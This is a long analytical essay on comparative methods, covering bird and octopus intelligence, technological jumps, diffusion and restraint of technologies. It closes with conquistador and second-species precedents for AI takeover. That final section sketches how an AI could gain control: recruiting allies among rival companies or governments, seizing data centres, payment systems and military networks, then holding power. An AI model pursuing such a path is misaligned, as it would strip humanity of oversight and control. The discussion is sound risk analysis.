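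The data on birds have the same problems. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, collected brain sizes for 1,473 species. Published brain sizes for one parakeet species varied so much that they overlapped with those of 159 other species. One data set gave a fairywren's weight as 0.98 grams instead of 9.8.

Hooper and colleagues then looked at 59 species of crows and their relatives. With one measure of how variable a bird's environment was, variability had no significant effect on brain size, but birds that stayed in one place had larger brains than nomads. With another measure, available for only 46 species, birds in more variable environments had larger brains, and movement had no significant effect. That effect of variability was no longer significant when the researchers reclassified species in which only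 some populations migrate.

These conclusions are less contradictory than they sound. The reclassification raised one p-value from 0.03 to 0.055, past the usual threshold of 0.05, but hardly changed the estimated effect. Treating each result as a yes or no exaggerates small differences, much as a cut-off does in a truth table.

Hooper and colleagues recommend testing what closely related animals can do instead of measuring their brains. North American crows and jays show why this may work better. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reports that Clark's nutcrackers, which depend on stored food, usually outperform their relatives at spatial tasks, while the highly social pinyon jay does better at tasks that resemble social problems. Depending on stored food and living socially may each have improved different abilities, in which case no single condition explains "intelligence".

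### Are the origins independent?

Birds and mammals have circuits in the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain, that process sensory information in similar ways. They could have inherited these circuits from their common ancestor, in which case intelligence in crows and apes would have evolved less independently than it seems.

In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice by tracking when each neuron formed and which genes it used. Neurons with similar jobs formed at different times and in different regions of the embryo, so the circuits probably evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the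 circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

The comparison with wings also shows the limits of the finding. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but both sets of wings evolved from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. Brains have inherited parts too. Labroots (2025) reports that some bird neurons, including some in the hippocampus, use genes in much the same way as their counterparts in mammals. The finding also leaves open whether a crow's ability to plan evolved separately from an ape's, because the researchers studied circuits for the senses.

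Some of the six groups in the table are more closely related to each other than to the rest. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) are sister groups, so they may have inherited their densely packed neurons from one ancestor. Apes, elephants and dolphins all started with a mammal's neocortex. The octopus is the most independent case, but even it has neurons, as the others do, and shares genes with them that go back to their wormlike common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages and look very different, yet they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in the common ancestor. Octopuses and apes could likewise have inherited something equally old but less visible that made intelligence possible in both.

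### What philosophers infer from convergence

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if we could replay the history of life from an early point, small accidents would change its course and nothing like humans would appear. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, replied that convergence is so common that something like humans would probably evolve again.

The philosopher Russell Powell (not the Powell of the primate study) takes a position between them in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He argues that a repeated trait counts against Gould only if the lineages didn't start with the same developmental machinery. If they did, the repetition may just show what that machinery tends to produce, and the machinery could itself have been an accident. Many famous examples of convergence fail this test. Powell thinks the evidence is better for basic minds, in which a brain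 combines sensory information to guide an active body, because vertebrates, arthropods such as insects, and octopuses and their relatives seem to have evolved them separately. He sees much less reason to expect a technological culture like ours, of which there is only one example.

Other writers have used evolution to argue about artificial intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had all achieved before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without a miracle, and that if evolution can do it, human engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second claim needs an independent reason to think that engineers can match or outdo natural selection, but they concentrate on another gap in the argument, which is whether intelligence was easy to evolve.

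### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ with life ever produces it. Anyone who wonders how hard it was must still live on a planet where it happened. The same would be true if intelligence evolved on most planets with life. We therefore can't infer which is true from our own existence, or from the existence of anything our ancestors needed in order to produce us. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*. It is a form of selecting on the outcome in which the selection is unintended and the negative cases can't be collected.

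Traits outside our own ancestry don't have this problem, because we would exist whether or not they had evolved. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Bats and dolphins have it, so the second possibility becomes 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, octopuses and crows are evidence that complex learning and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

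This evidence doesn't rule out extraordinary luck at other points. The first neurons may have been very hard to evolve, and every animal in the table inherited them. The step from an ape's or a crow's abilities to ours may also have been very hard. Octopus and crow brains may work in ways that evolution couldn't have extended to human level, just as a chess program can beat any person without being a step towards general intelligence.

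The first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from following. Humans have helped to wipe out many species and now occupy the position that a rival would need. In that case, most technological species would find themselves alone even if the last step to advanced technology were easy, so the fact that only humans have taken it may be weak evidence that it was hard.

Timing provides some further evidence. Let a *hard step* be one that would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Of all planets like ours that ever produce intelligence, the share that would do so this early is therefore

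(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

That probability is about a fifth for seven steps, but only about 1 in 56,000 for fifty. Our ancestors may have needed a few very lucky steps, but probably not dozens. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even one could be a serious obstacle, because we can't tell from the timing how improbable each step was.

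All of this assumes that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist (the *self-sampling assumption*). Some philosophers add the *self-indication assumption*, that our existence is itself a reason to favour theories on which more observers like us exist. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers as there would be if it evolved on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The self-indication assumption therefore favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that the evidence from octopuses and crows adds little.

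Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Defenders of the assumption who accept that result may also accept the one about intelligence. Without the assumption, the case that intelligence evolves easily has to rest on the evidence from animals, which covers only the steps from the first nervous systems to the brains of crows and elephants.

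## Technologies and institutions as precedents for AI

Forecasters usually compare AI with earlier technologies when they ask how smoothly its abilities will improve, how soon people will reorganise their work around it, or whether governments could hold it back. Comparisons with animals can suggest how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, but they don't help with these questions.

### Sudden jumps in progress

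Much of the historical evidence on sudden jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last expanded in 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each new record, the researchers calculated

jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

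Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, achieved in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years, and *robust* if the new record was also clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust.

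Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), one of the project's main researchers, describes them and suggests some explanations.

| Event | What jumped | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | start of a century of much faster growth |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | one engineer's ambition |
| First and second transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | speed of a short message | new method, one persistent backer |
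| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | demand for a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | planes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | busy crossing, new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | new source of energy, huge spending |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon | a missile needs great speed to fly that far |
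| A new superconductor, 1987 | warmest temperature of superconduction | new class of materials |

By the method of agreement, none of these explanations is necessary for a large jump. New physics made nuclear weapons possible, but the *Great Eastern*, also a large jump, was just a very big ship. A scientific breakthrough is not sufficient either, since penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

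The most useful result is a mechanism that explains at least two of the ten jumps. Planes improved steadily from 1903, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first plane to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped because range passed a threshold, even though neither range nor speed had to increase suddenly. Missiles produced a similar jump, and Grace points out that someone tracking their speed and range could have predicted it.

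The study includes negative cases, since 18 of the trends had no jump of more than ten years. But the researchers picked trends that they thought might contain jumps, which is a mild form of selecting on the outcome. They therefore call their rate a loose upper bound, which makes it better evidence that large jumps are rare than that they are common.

The rate also depends on the unit. Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends, but in only 1.4% of new data points, and on average once per thousand years of each trend. The first figure applies to a technology's whole recorded history, the second to its next record and the third to its next year. The ten events also aren't fully independent. Four concern the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, and the 1919 flight counts towards both the passenger and weapons trends.

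A bigger problem is that an event can be a jump on one measure and not on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the warships used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

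Large jumps were most common in simple features of a product, such as height or size, where 11 of 16 trends had one. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its job had a large jump. Six trends is a small sample, but the result suggests that we should be careful about treating a jump in some striking measurement as a jump in usefulness.

### The same measure applied to AI in 2026

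AI's progress in 2026 shows how much the choice of metric matters. The calculations below are illustrative and do not come from AI Impacts.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and more than the earlier trend predicted. At 14 points a year, five points is equivalent to about four months of progress, and the jump is smaller still after we subtract the time since the previous record.

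In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

| Metric | Change | Earlier rate | Progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | 5 points | 14 points a year | 4 months |
| Capabilities index | 5 points | 6 points a year (models without a reasoning feature) | 10 months |
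| Famous open problems | 32 solved | fewer than one a year (average, 1992–2025) | over 34 years |
| Famous open problems | 32 solved | four a year (best earlier year) | 8 years |

Mathematics had a jump of more than three decades if we measure it by the average rate of earlier progress, but it falls short of the ten-year threshold if we use the rate of the best earlier year. It also falls short if we treat each solution as a separate record, because one problem equals only about a year of earlier progress. A count of solved problems can therefore speed up dramatically without any single jump.

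The index, however, could hardly show a jump by this standard. A ten-year jump would require a rise of 140 points at once, nearly three times the total rise since March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.

The mechanism behind the 1919 flight may explain how both results can be true. A problem counts only when someone solves it completely, so a model that gets steadily better at proofs may add nothing to the count for years and then solve many problems within months. But companies also began to spend far more on such problems, which could produce the same pattern. Records of partial results and failed attempts would help separate the two explanations.

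Other metrics also give conflicting results. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August before most of the mathematical results, reports that disclosed flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. It reports no acceleration in the chess program Stockfish or in the best proven bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. Across all software, the number of newly disclosed flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so growth in exploited flaws may yet catch up.

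### How fast a technology changes the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. The last stage moves only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, however fast the first stage goes.

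Their main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied in 1990. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings, but they had to retrain workers and managers for the new layout.

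This is good within-case evidence because it shows what caused the delay. Comparing cases helps show how typical the delay was. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. But newer technologies spread faster, so the average is probably too long for a technology invented now.

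Generative AI has spread quickly when measured by how many people use it, but more slowly when measured by how much they use it. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using it within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most of these people used generative AI rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account.

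The gap may be closing. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 13-fold a year, six times the pace for computing power and 54 times that for electricity in the century to 1973. Lower prices remove one obstacle to adoption, but the delay in the factories came mainly from the need to reorganise them, which cheaper electricity would not have removed.

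Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that workers were already adopting AI without waiting for their employers, and that sufficiently advanced AI could speed up its own spread. Dynamos and early computers could not redesign a factory or train its staff. People did this work in every case compared, so the comparison can't show how long it takes when AI can do it.

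The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* later in 2025, members of both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. The history of electricity can't settle their main remaining disagreement, which is about when, if ever, AI will gain this ability that the precedents lacked.

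### Japan and the industrial revolutions

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses several historical cases to compare two theories of how technology affects national power. According to the older theory, a country moves ahead by dominating the most important new industries and collecting the profits. Ding argues that it moves ahead by spreading a *general-purpose technology*, one with uses throughout the economy, across many industries. This depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology than on having a few brilliant inventors.

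| Period | Leader in new industries | Leader in spreading general-purpose technology | Country that came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| Second industrial revolution | Germany and the United States, in different industries | United States | United States |
| Information revolution | Japan, in several industries | United States | United States |

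Britain led on both counts, so the first row doesn't help us choose between the theories, though Ding also uses the timing of Britain's growth as evidence. The second row is ambiguous because Germany led in chemicals while American firms were strong in other new industries. Japan is the best test. By the late 1980s, its companies made most of the world's memory chips and much of its consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding attributes this to the slower spread of computers through the rest of the Japanese economy, and to American universities, which trained far more software engineers.

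Skocpol's critics wanted her to include cases like Japan, where the rival theory predicts an outcome that doesn't occur. Japan refutes the older theory if the theory is that leading the new industries is sufficient for that outcome, but it is much weaker evidence if the theory is only that such leadership helps. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, its share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and its population was ageing. Any of these could have cancelled the benefit of its lead in chips. Mill made the same objection to judging tariffs by a country's wealth.

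The case also doesn't prove Ding's own theory, because America differed from Japan in many ways besides its engineers. The evidence that engineers mattered has to come from tracing how computers spread in each country.

Ding concludes that US-China competition over AI will depend less on which country builds the best model first than on which spreads AI more widely, and that the result will take decades to appear. This forecast has the same gap as Narayanan and Kapoor's. In all three periods, a country needed trained people to adapt the technology to each industry. If AI can do much of that engineering, a country with few engineers might spread it quickly, and an early lead in building models might matter more than it did for chips.

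### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace's essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists technologies that people have restrained, including human cloning, genetic engineering, nuclear power and several kinds of weapon, in response to the argument that nobody can slow down a technology as valuable as AI. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that restraint is impossible. In 1997 scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult, and in 2018 the first monkeys cloned by the same method, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

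Because the list consists of successes, it can't show how often restraint works or what it requires. Grace also acknowledges that some of the weapons may not have been useful. Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, covers a more varied set: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He distinguishes technologies that depend on physical materials, which governments can track, from those that people can copy.

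The next table puts six attempts at restraint side by side, with failures included. The coding is a rough one for illustration.

| Technology | Large advantage in ignoring the limits | Violations easy to detect | Limits held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | no | no | yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | no | yes | yes |
| Nuclear weapons (spread to new countries) | yes | yes | yes |
| Recombinant DNA | yes | no | no |
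| Biological weapons | yes | no | no |
| Strong encryption | yes | no | no |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led countries to phase out nearly all production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They adopted strict safety rules in 1975 and relaxed them within a few years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly expanded its programme. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until about 2000, when it lifted most of the controls.

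Comparison rules out several simple claims. Cloning shows that restraint doesn't require easy detection, and nuclear weapons show that it can work even when a country would gain a lot by breaking the limits. In the notation of QCA, with A for a large advantage and D for easy detection, the solution is

a + D → limits held

Limits held where there was little to gain from ignoring them or where violations were easy to detect. This rule is plausible and covers all four combinations, but the table barely tests it. Only the last three cases share a combination, so only they could have contradicted the rule by having different outcomes. If we assigned three successes and three failures to the six cases at random, those three would all have the same outcome in one assignment out of ten. Whoever chose the conditions also already knew the outcomes.

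The coding can also be disputed. Biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA largely because the accidents they had feared didn't happen. If limits count as a success when they last as long as people think they're necessary, that case becomes a "yes" and contradicts the two below it. If the outcome is how many weapons exist, nuclear weapons become a "no", since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands.

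The table omits other conditions that may have mattered. Chemical companies found substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Adding even one of these conditions would leave some combinations without a case.

If the rule is roughly right, detecting violations matters a great deal for AI, because ignoring limits would bring a large advantage. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for halting the development of superintelligent AI, propose such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train a model, and inspectors would track specialised AI chips. The proposal treats AI like nuclear weapons, tracking chips as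 nuclear inspectors track uranium.

The comparison holds as long as building a dangerous model takes a large and conspicuous stock of chips. But people can copy a finished model, as they can an encryption program, and better methods may reduce the number of chips needed to build a new one. AI could therefore start in the nuclear row of the table and move to the encryption row. None of the six technologies clearly made that move while its limits were in force, so judging the proposal requires studying how many chips a given ability takes and how fast that number is falling.

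## Conquests and species as precedents for AI takeover

People who want international limits on AI usually fear that AI systems could take control from humanity and keep it. No such takeover has happened, so they and their opponents argue from cases in which a small or clever group came to rule a much larger one.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that three Iberian commanders had conquered huge regions without godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. He was responding to a common objection to the fear of AI takeover, that a dangerous AI would need one of these advantages to win because it would start in one laboratory with little money and no army.

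### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan. He lost the city in a revolt in 1520 and captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, and ruled through him and then through puppet rulers. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, took a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

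Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally take over a large region even if its technology and strategy are only somewhat better, it knows little about the place, and its leaders are fighting each other. By analogy, better targeting software, cyberattacks and persuasion might be enough for an AI to take over, without swarms of tiny robots. The war could be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and the advisers could be in charge by the end.

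He thought technology alone didn't explain the conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and left, they would probably not have taken over Mexico. He thought the Spaniards and Portuguese also needed the strategic and diplomatic skill they had gained from earlier conquests. But this is a guess, because all three commanders had both the equipment and the experience, so there is no case of equipment without experience to compare.

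Historians also disagree about how much the equipment mattered. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, credits Europe's "gunpowder technology", which for him includes tactics, training and supply as well as weapons. Sharman, in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that the innovations that changed warfare within Europe were absent from its overseas expeditions. He credits local allies and, above all, the Europeans' habit of deferring to powerful states. "Somewhat better" also understates the gap in the Americas, where the defenders had no horses, iron or steel.

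### Was it disease?

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, commented that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed a large part of the Native American population but spared most Europeans. Barnett compared the Americas with Africa, where many states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. He argued that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had the immunity that Native Americans lacked.

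This is the method of difference, but the cases are poorly matched. Many African armies had iron weapons, and some had cavalry. Malaria and yellow fever also killed invaders in large numbers in tropical Africa, so the invaders' weapons and experience might have been enough in a healthier climate. Kokotajlo similarly argued that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there doesn't show that their other advantages were too small.

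His main reply used elimination. Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic, so a small force can succeed without one. Hoffman also argues that disease can't explain Portuguese success in South Asia, where people had the same immunity as Europeans.

The inference is valid against the claim that disease is necessary, but it doesn't show that disease was unimportant in Mexico and Peru. Albuquerque's ships let him choose which port to attack and withdraw to sea if he lost. Pizarro did not have this advantage in the Andes, but smallpox may have made up for the lack of it.

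Hoffman also argues that disease can't explain why Europeans, rather than the Chinese or Ottomans, conquered the Americas, because Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity. That is true, but disease could still explain why the Americas fell when Africa did not, which was Barnett's question.

Kokotajlo also argued that disease could not have mattered enough to make his cases unalarming. If they suggest that a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size, then adjusting for a disease that cut the defenders' strength by 90% would lower that figure to 1,000, which is still alarming. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses.

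So they disagreed about whether disease interacted with other causes of the conquests. Kokotajlo's arithmetic works if deaths reduce a society's strength in proportion. It fails if an epidemic kills a ruler, the heirs fight over the succession, and an outsider can then pick a side. Something like this happened in Peru, where an epidemic killed the emperor and helped to start a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Hoffman doubts that the disease was smallpox, which had probably not reached the Incas by then. The 90% figure is roughly the loss over a century or more of repeated epidemics, not the loss by the time the conquerors arrived.

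The order of events in Mexico supports both sides. Cortés seized the emperor before smallpox arrived, so the epidemic can't explain that success. But the Aztecs then drove him out, and he took the city only after smallpox had struck it. The two attempts differed in much besides disease, so they aren't a true matched pair, even though they involved the same commander and the same city a year apart. By 1521 Cortés had twice as many Spaniards, a small fleet on the lake and a huge allied army. Hoffman adds that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, and that enough Aztec warriors survived to hold out for three months.

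Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests, and wrote down his predictions before starting the first. He was 80% confident that he would conclude Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease. He did conclude that, and thought the chance was possibly above 50%. Recording predictions makes it harder to fit the evidence to a view afterwards. But if the chance was 50%, disease would still have played a large part in the result.

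He also proposed a way to test whether disease was the main cause. If it was, small groups of outsiders should have taken over parts of Europe after the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the population in many places. He expected to find few examples. The closest example may be the Ottomans, who entered a Byzantine civil war as allies of one side and occupied Gallipoli in 1354, seven years after plague reached Constantinople. But they were a neighbouring state with a real army, and they needed another century to take Constantinople.

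### Empires or ports

The table gives a rough coding of the three conquests and of Barnett's African case, with two versions of the outcome.

| Case | Better weapons or ships | Experience of conquest | Epidemic among defenders | Local allies | Took a foothold | Took a large territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Peru, from 1532 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
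| Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tropical Africa, 1500–1870 | yes | yes | no | in places | yes | mostly no |

If the outcome to be explained is a foothold, Kokotajlo is right that an epidemic isn't necessary. But every case then has that outcome, so the table can't show whether weapons, experience or allies made a difference. If the outcome is a large territory, Barnett's explanation fits, because the epidemic is present in both successes and absent from both failures. No other condition clearly separates the successes from the failures.

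Barnett objected that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports. Kokotajlo replied that this made no difference, since Albuquerque had still beaten much larger forces, and that Malacca was a city-state in its own right. That is a fair reply on whether a small force can beat a larger one, but a weaker one on whether an AI could take over the world, which is more like ruling Mexico than holding a port.

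Reviews of Sharman's later book, *Empires of the Weak*, support the distinction. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* reports his view that before 1800 Western Europeans created notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. Elsewhere they held mostly small coastal settlements. The Asian Review of Books' review, *Empires of the Weak*, says they often held these only because the local ruler allowed it. Even in the Americas, Europeans took decades or centuries after their first victories to gain real control, so coding Mexico as "conquered" in 1521 makes the takeover look faster than it was.

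### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered and rejected the charge that he had cherry-picked his cases. He argued that three such conquerors from one small region within 30 years could hardly be a coincidence. He had also predicted a third from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro, then looked for one and found Albuquerque.

The prediction is some evidence, but he was looking for another success, and such a search won't turn up failures. The three cases are also not independent, because Pizarro consulted Cortés before sailing and copied his plan of capturing the emperor. Together the cases are good evidence that Iberians around 1500 had some advantage, but much weaker evidence about what small forces can usually do.

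When Kokotajlo gave a talk in June 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a listener asked about failed conquistadors. Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If Cortés and Pizarro were the only successes, the success rate would be between 14% and 25%. He added that the failed parties had found no empire to conquer, in which case they may not belong in the comparison.

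Some failed conquests are harder to dismiss. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, a larger force than Cortés had started with. He spent three years looking for another Peru before he died, and about half his men survived. Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, founded towns in southern Chile in the early 1550s. The Mapuche killed him in 1553 and stayed independent for most of the next three centuries.

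| Case | Better weapons | Experience | Epidemic | Local allies | One ruler to capture | Took a large territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Peru | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Southern Chile | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Florida and beyond | yes | yes | uncertain | few | no | no |

Chile had all four of the original conditions, so the four together are not sufficient. The added condition restores the pattern, because the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru could capture one man whom millions obeyed, while the Mapuche had no such ruler. The fragmented Maya also held out, and their last kingdom fell only in 1697. But this condition was chosen knowing which expeditions failed, so the table doesn't test it.

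If the condition is real, it matters for AI takeover. The world has no single emperor, which makes it more like Chile than Peru. But capturing a few data centres, payment systems and military networks may now be as useful as capturing Atahualpa was.

Chile also offers some support for Kokotajlo's idea that experience was decisive. Lautaro, who led the army that killed Valdivia, had been his servant and knew how Spanish cavalry fought.

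### Who conquered whom

By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders. About 99% of the attacking army was therefore native. Within these ranges, the defenders could have outnumbered the attackers by almost four to one or been outnumbered by five to two.

Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that he attributes the Aztecs' defeat to disease, local political rivalries and Spanish steel. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, he thinks such factors explain the conquest only in combination. If so, ranking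 them makes little sense, like asking whether the short circuit or the oxygen contributed more to a house fire.

Pizarro's first victory is the best evidence that conquerors did not always need allies. He had none when his men defeated an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured Atahualpa. But he needed allies to keep what he had taken. In 1536, the Incas besieged Cuzco with more than 100,000 men, and 190 Spaniards held the city with the help of Andean allies.

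With its allies, Cortés's side was not tiny by the time it won. This weakens Kokotajlo's claim about numbers but strengthens his account of how takeovers happen. In his talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as a mostly diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades some people to obey, wins a fight with their help, and uses the victory to recruit more. An AI could start small in the same way if rival companies or governments each wanted its help against the others.

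The allies had defeated the Aztecs, but the Spaniards ended up ruling the allies as well. Kokotajlo wondered whether disease had made that betrayal possible. It may have, since later epidemics kept reducing the native population while settlers kept arriving from Spain. An AI that won with human help would also need some way to stay in power afterwards.

### The one dominant species

Another argument relies on a single precedent. Humans control the fate of gorillas because we are more intelligent, not stronger, so we should worry about building something more intelligent than ourselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Richard Ngo, then an AI safety researcher, called a similar argument the second species argument in 2020, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a version of it in a report on power-seeking AI.

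Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use humans' dominance over other species as a precedent in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents their case, intelligence made humans dominant, and a greater intelligence would surely take our place. They think AI could do this without hating us, just as we destroy orangutans' forests for the land even though most people wish orangutans well.

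Humans differ from other apes in many ways. We have language, hands suited to making things, and the ability to cooperate with strangers, and each generation adds to what the last one knew. Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows that one or more of these differences gave us control, but it doesn't show which.

Our own history helps separate some of the possible causes of human dominance. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time there were at most a few million of us. Our brains have not grown since, so individual intelligence alone can't explain why we now dominate the planet. Farming, writing and accumulated knowledge must account for much of the change, though intelligence may have been necessary for all of them.

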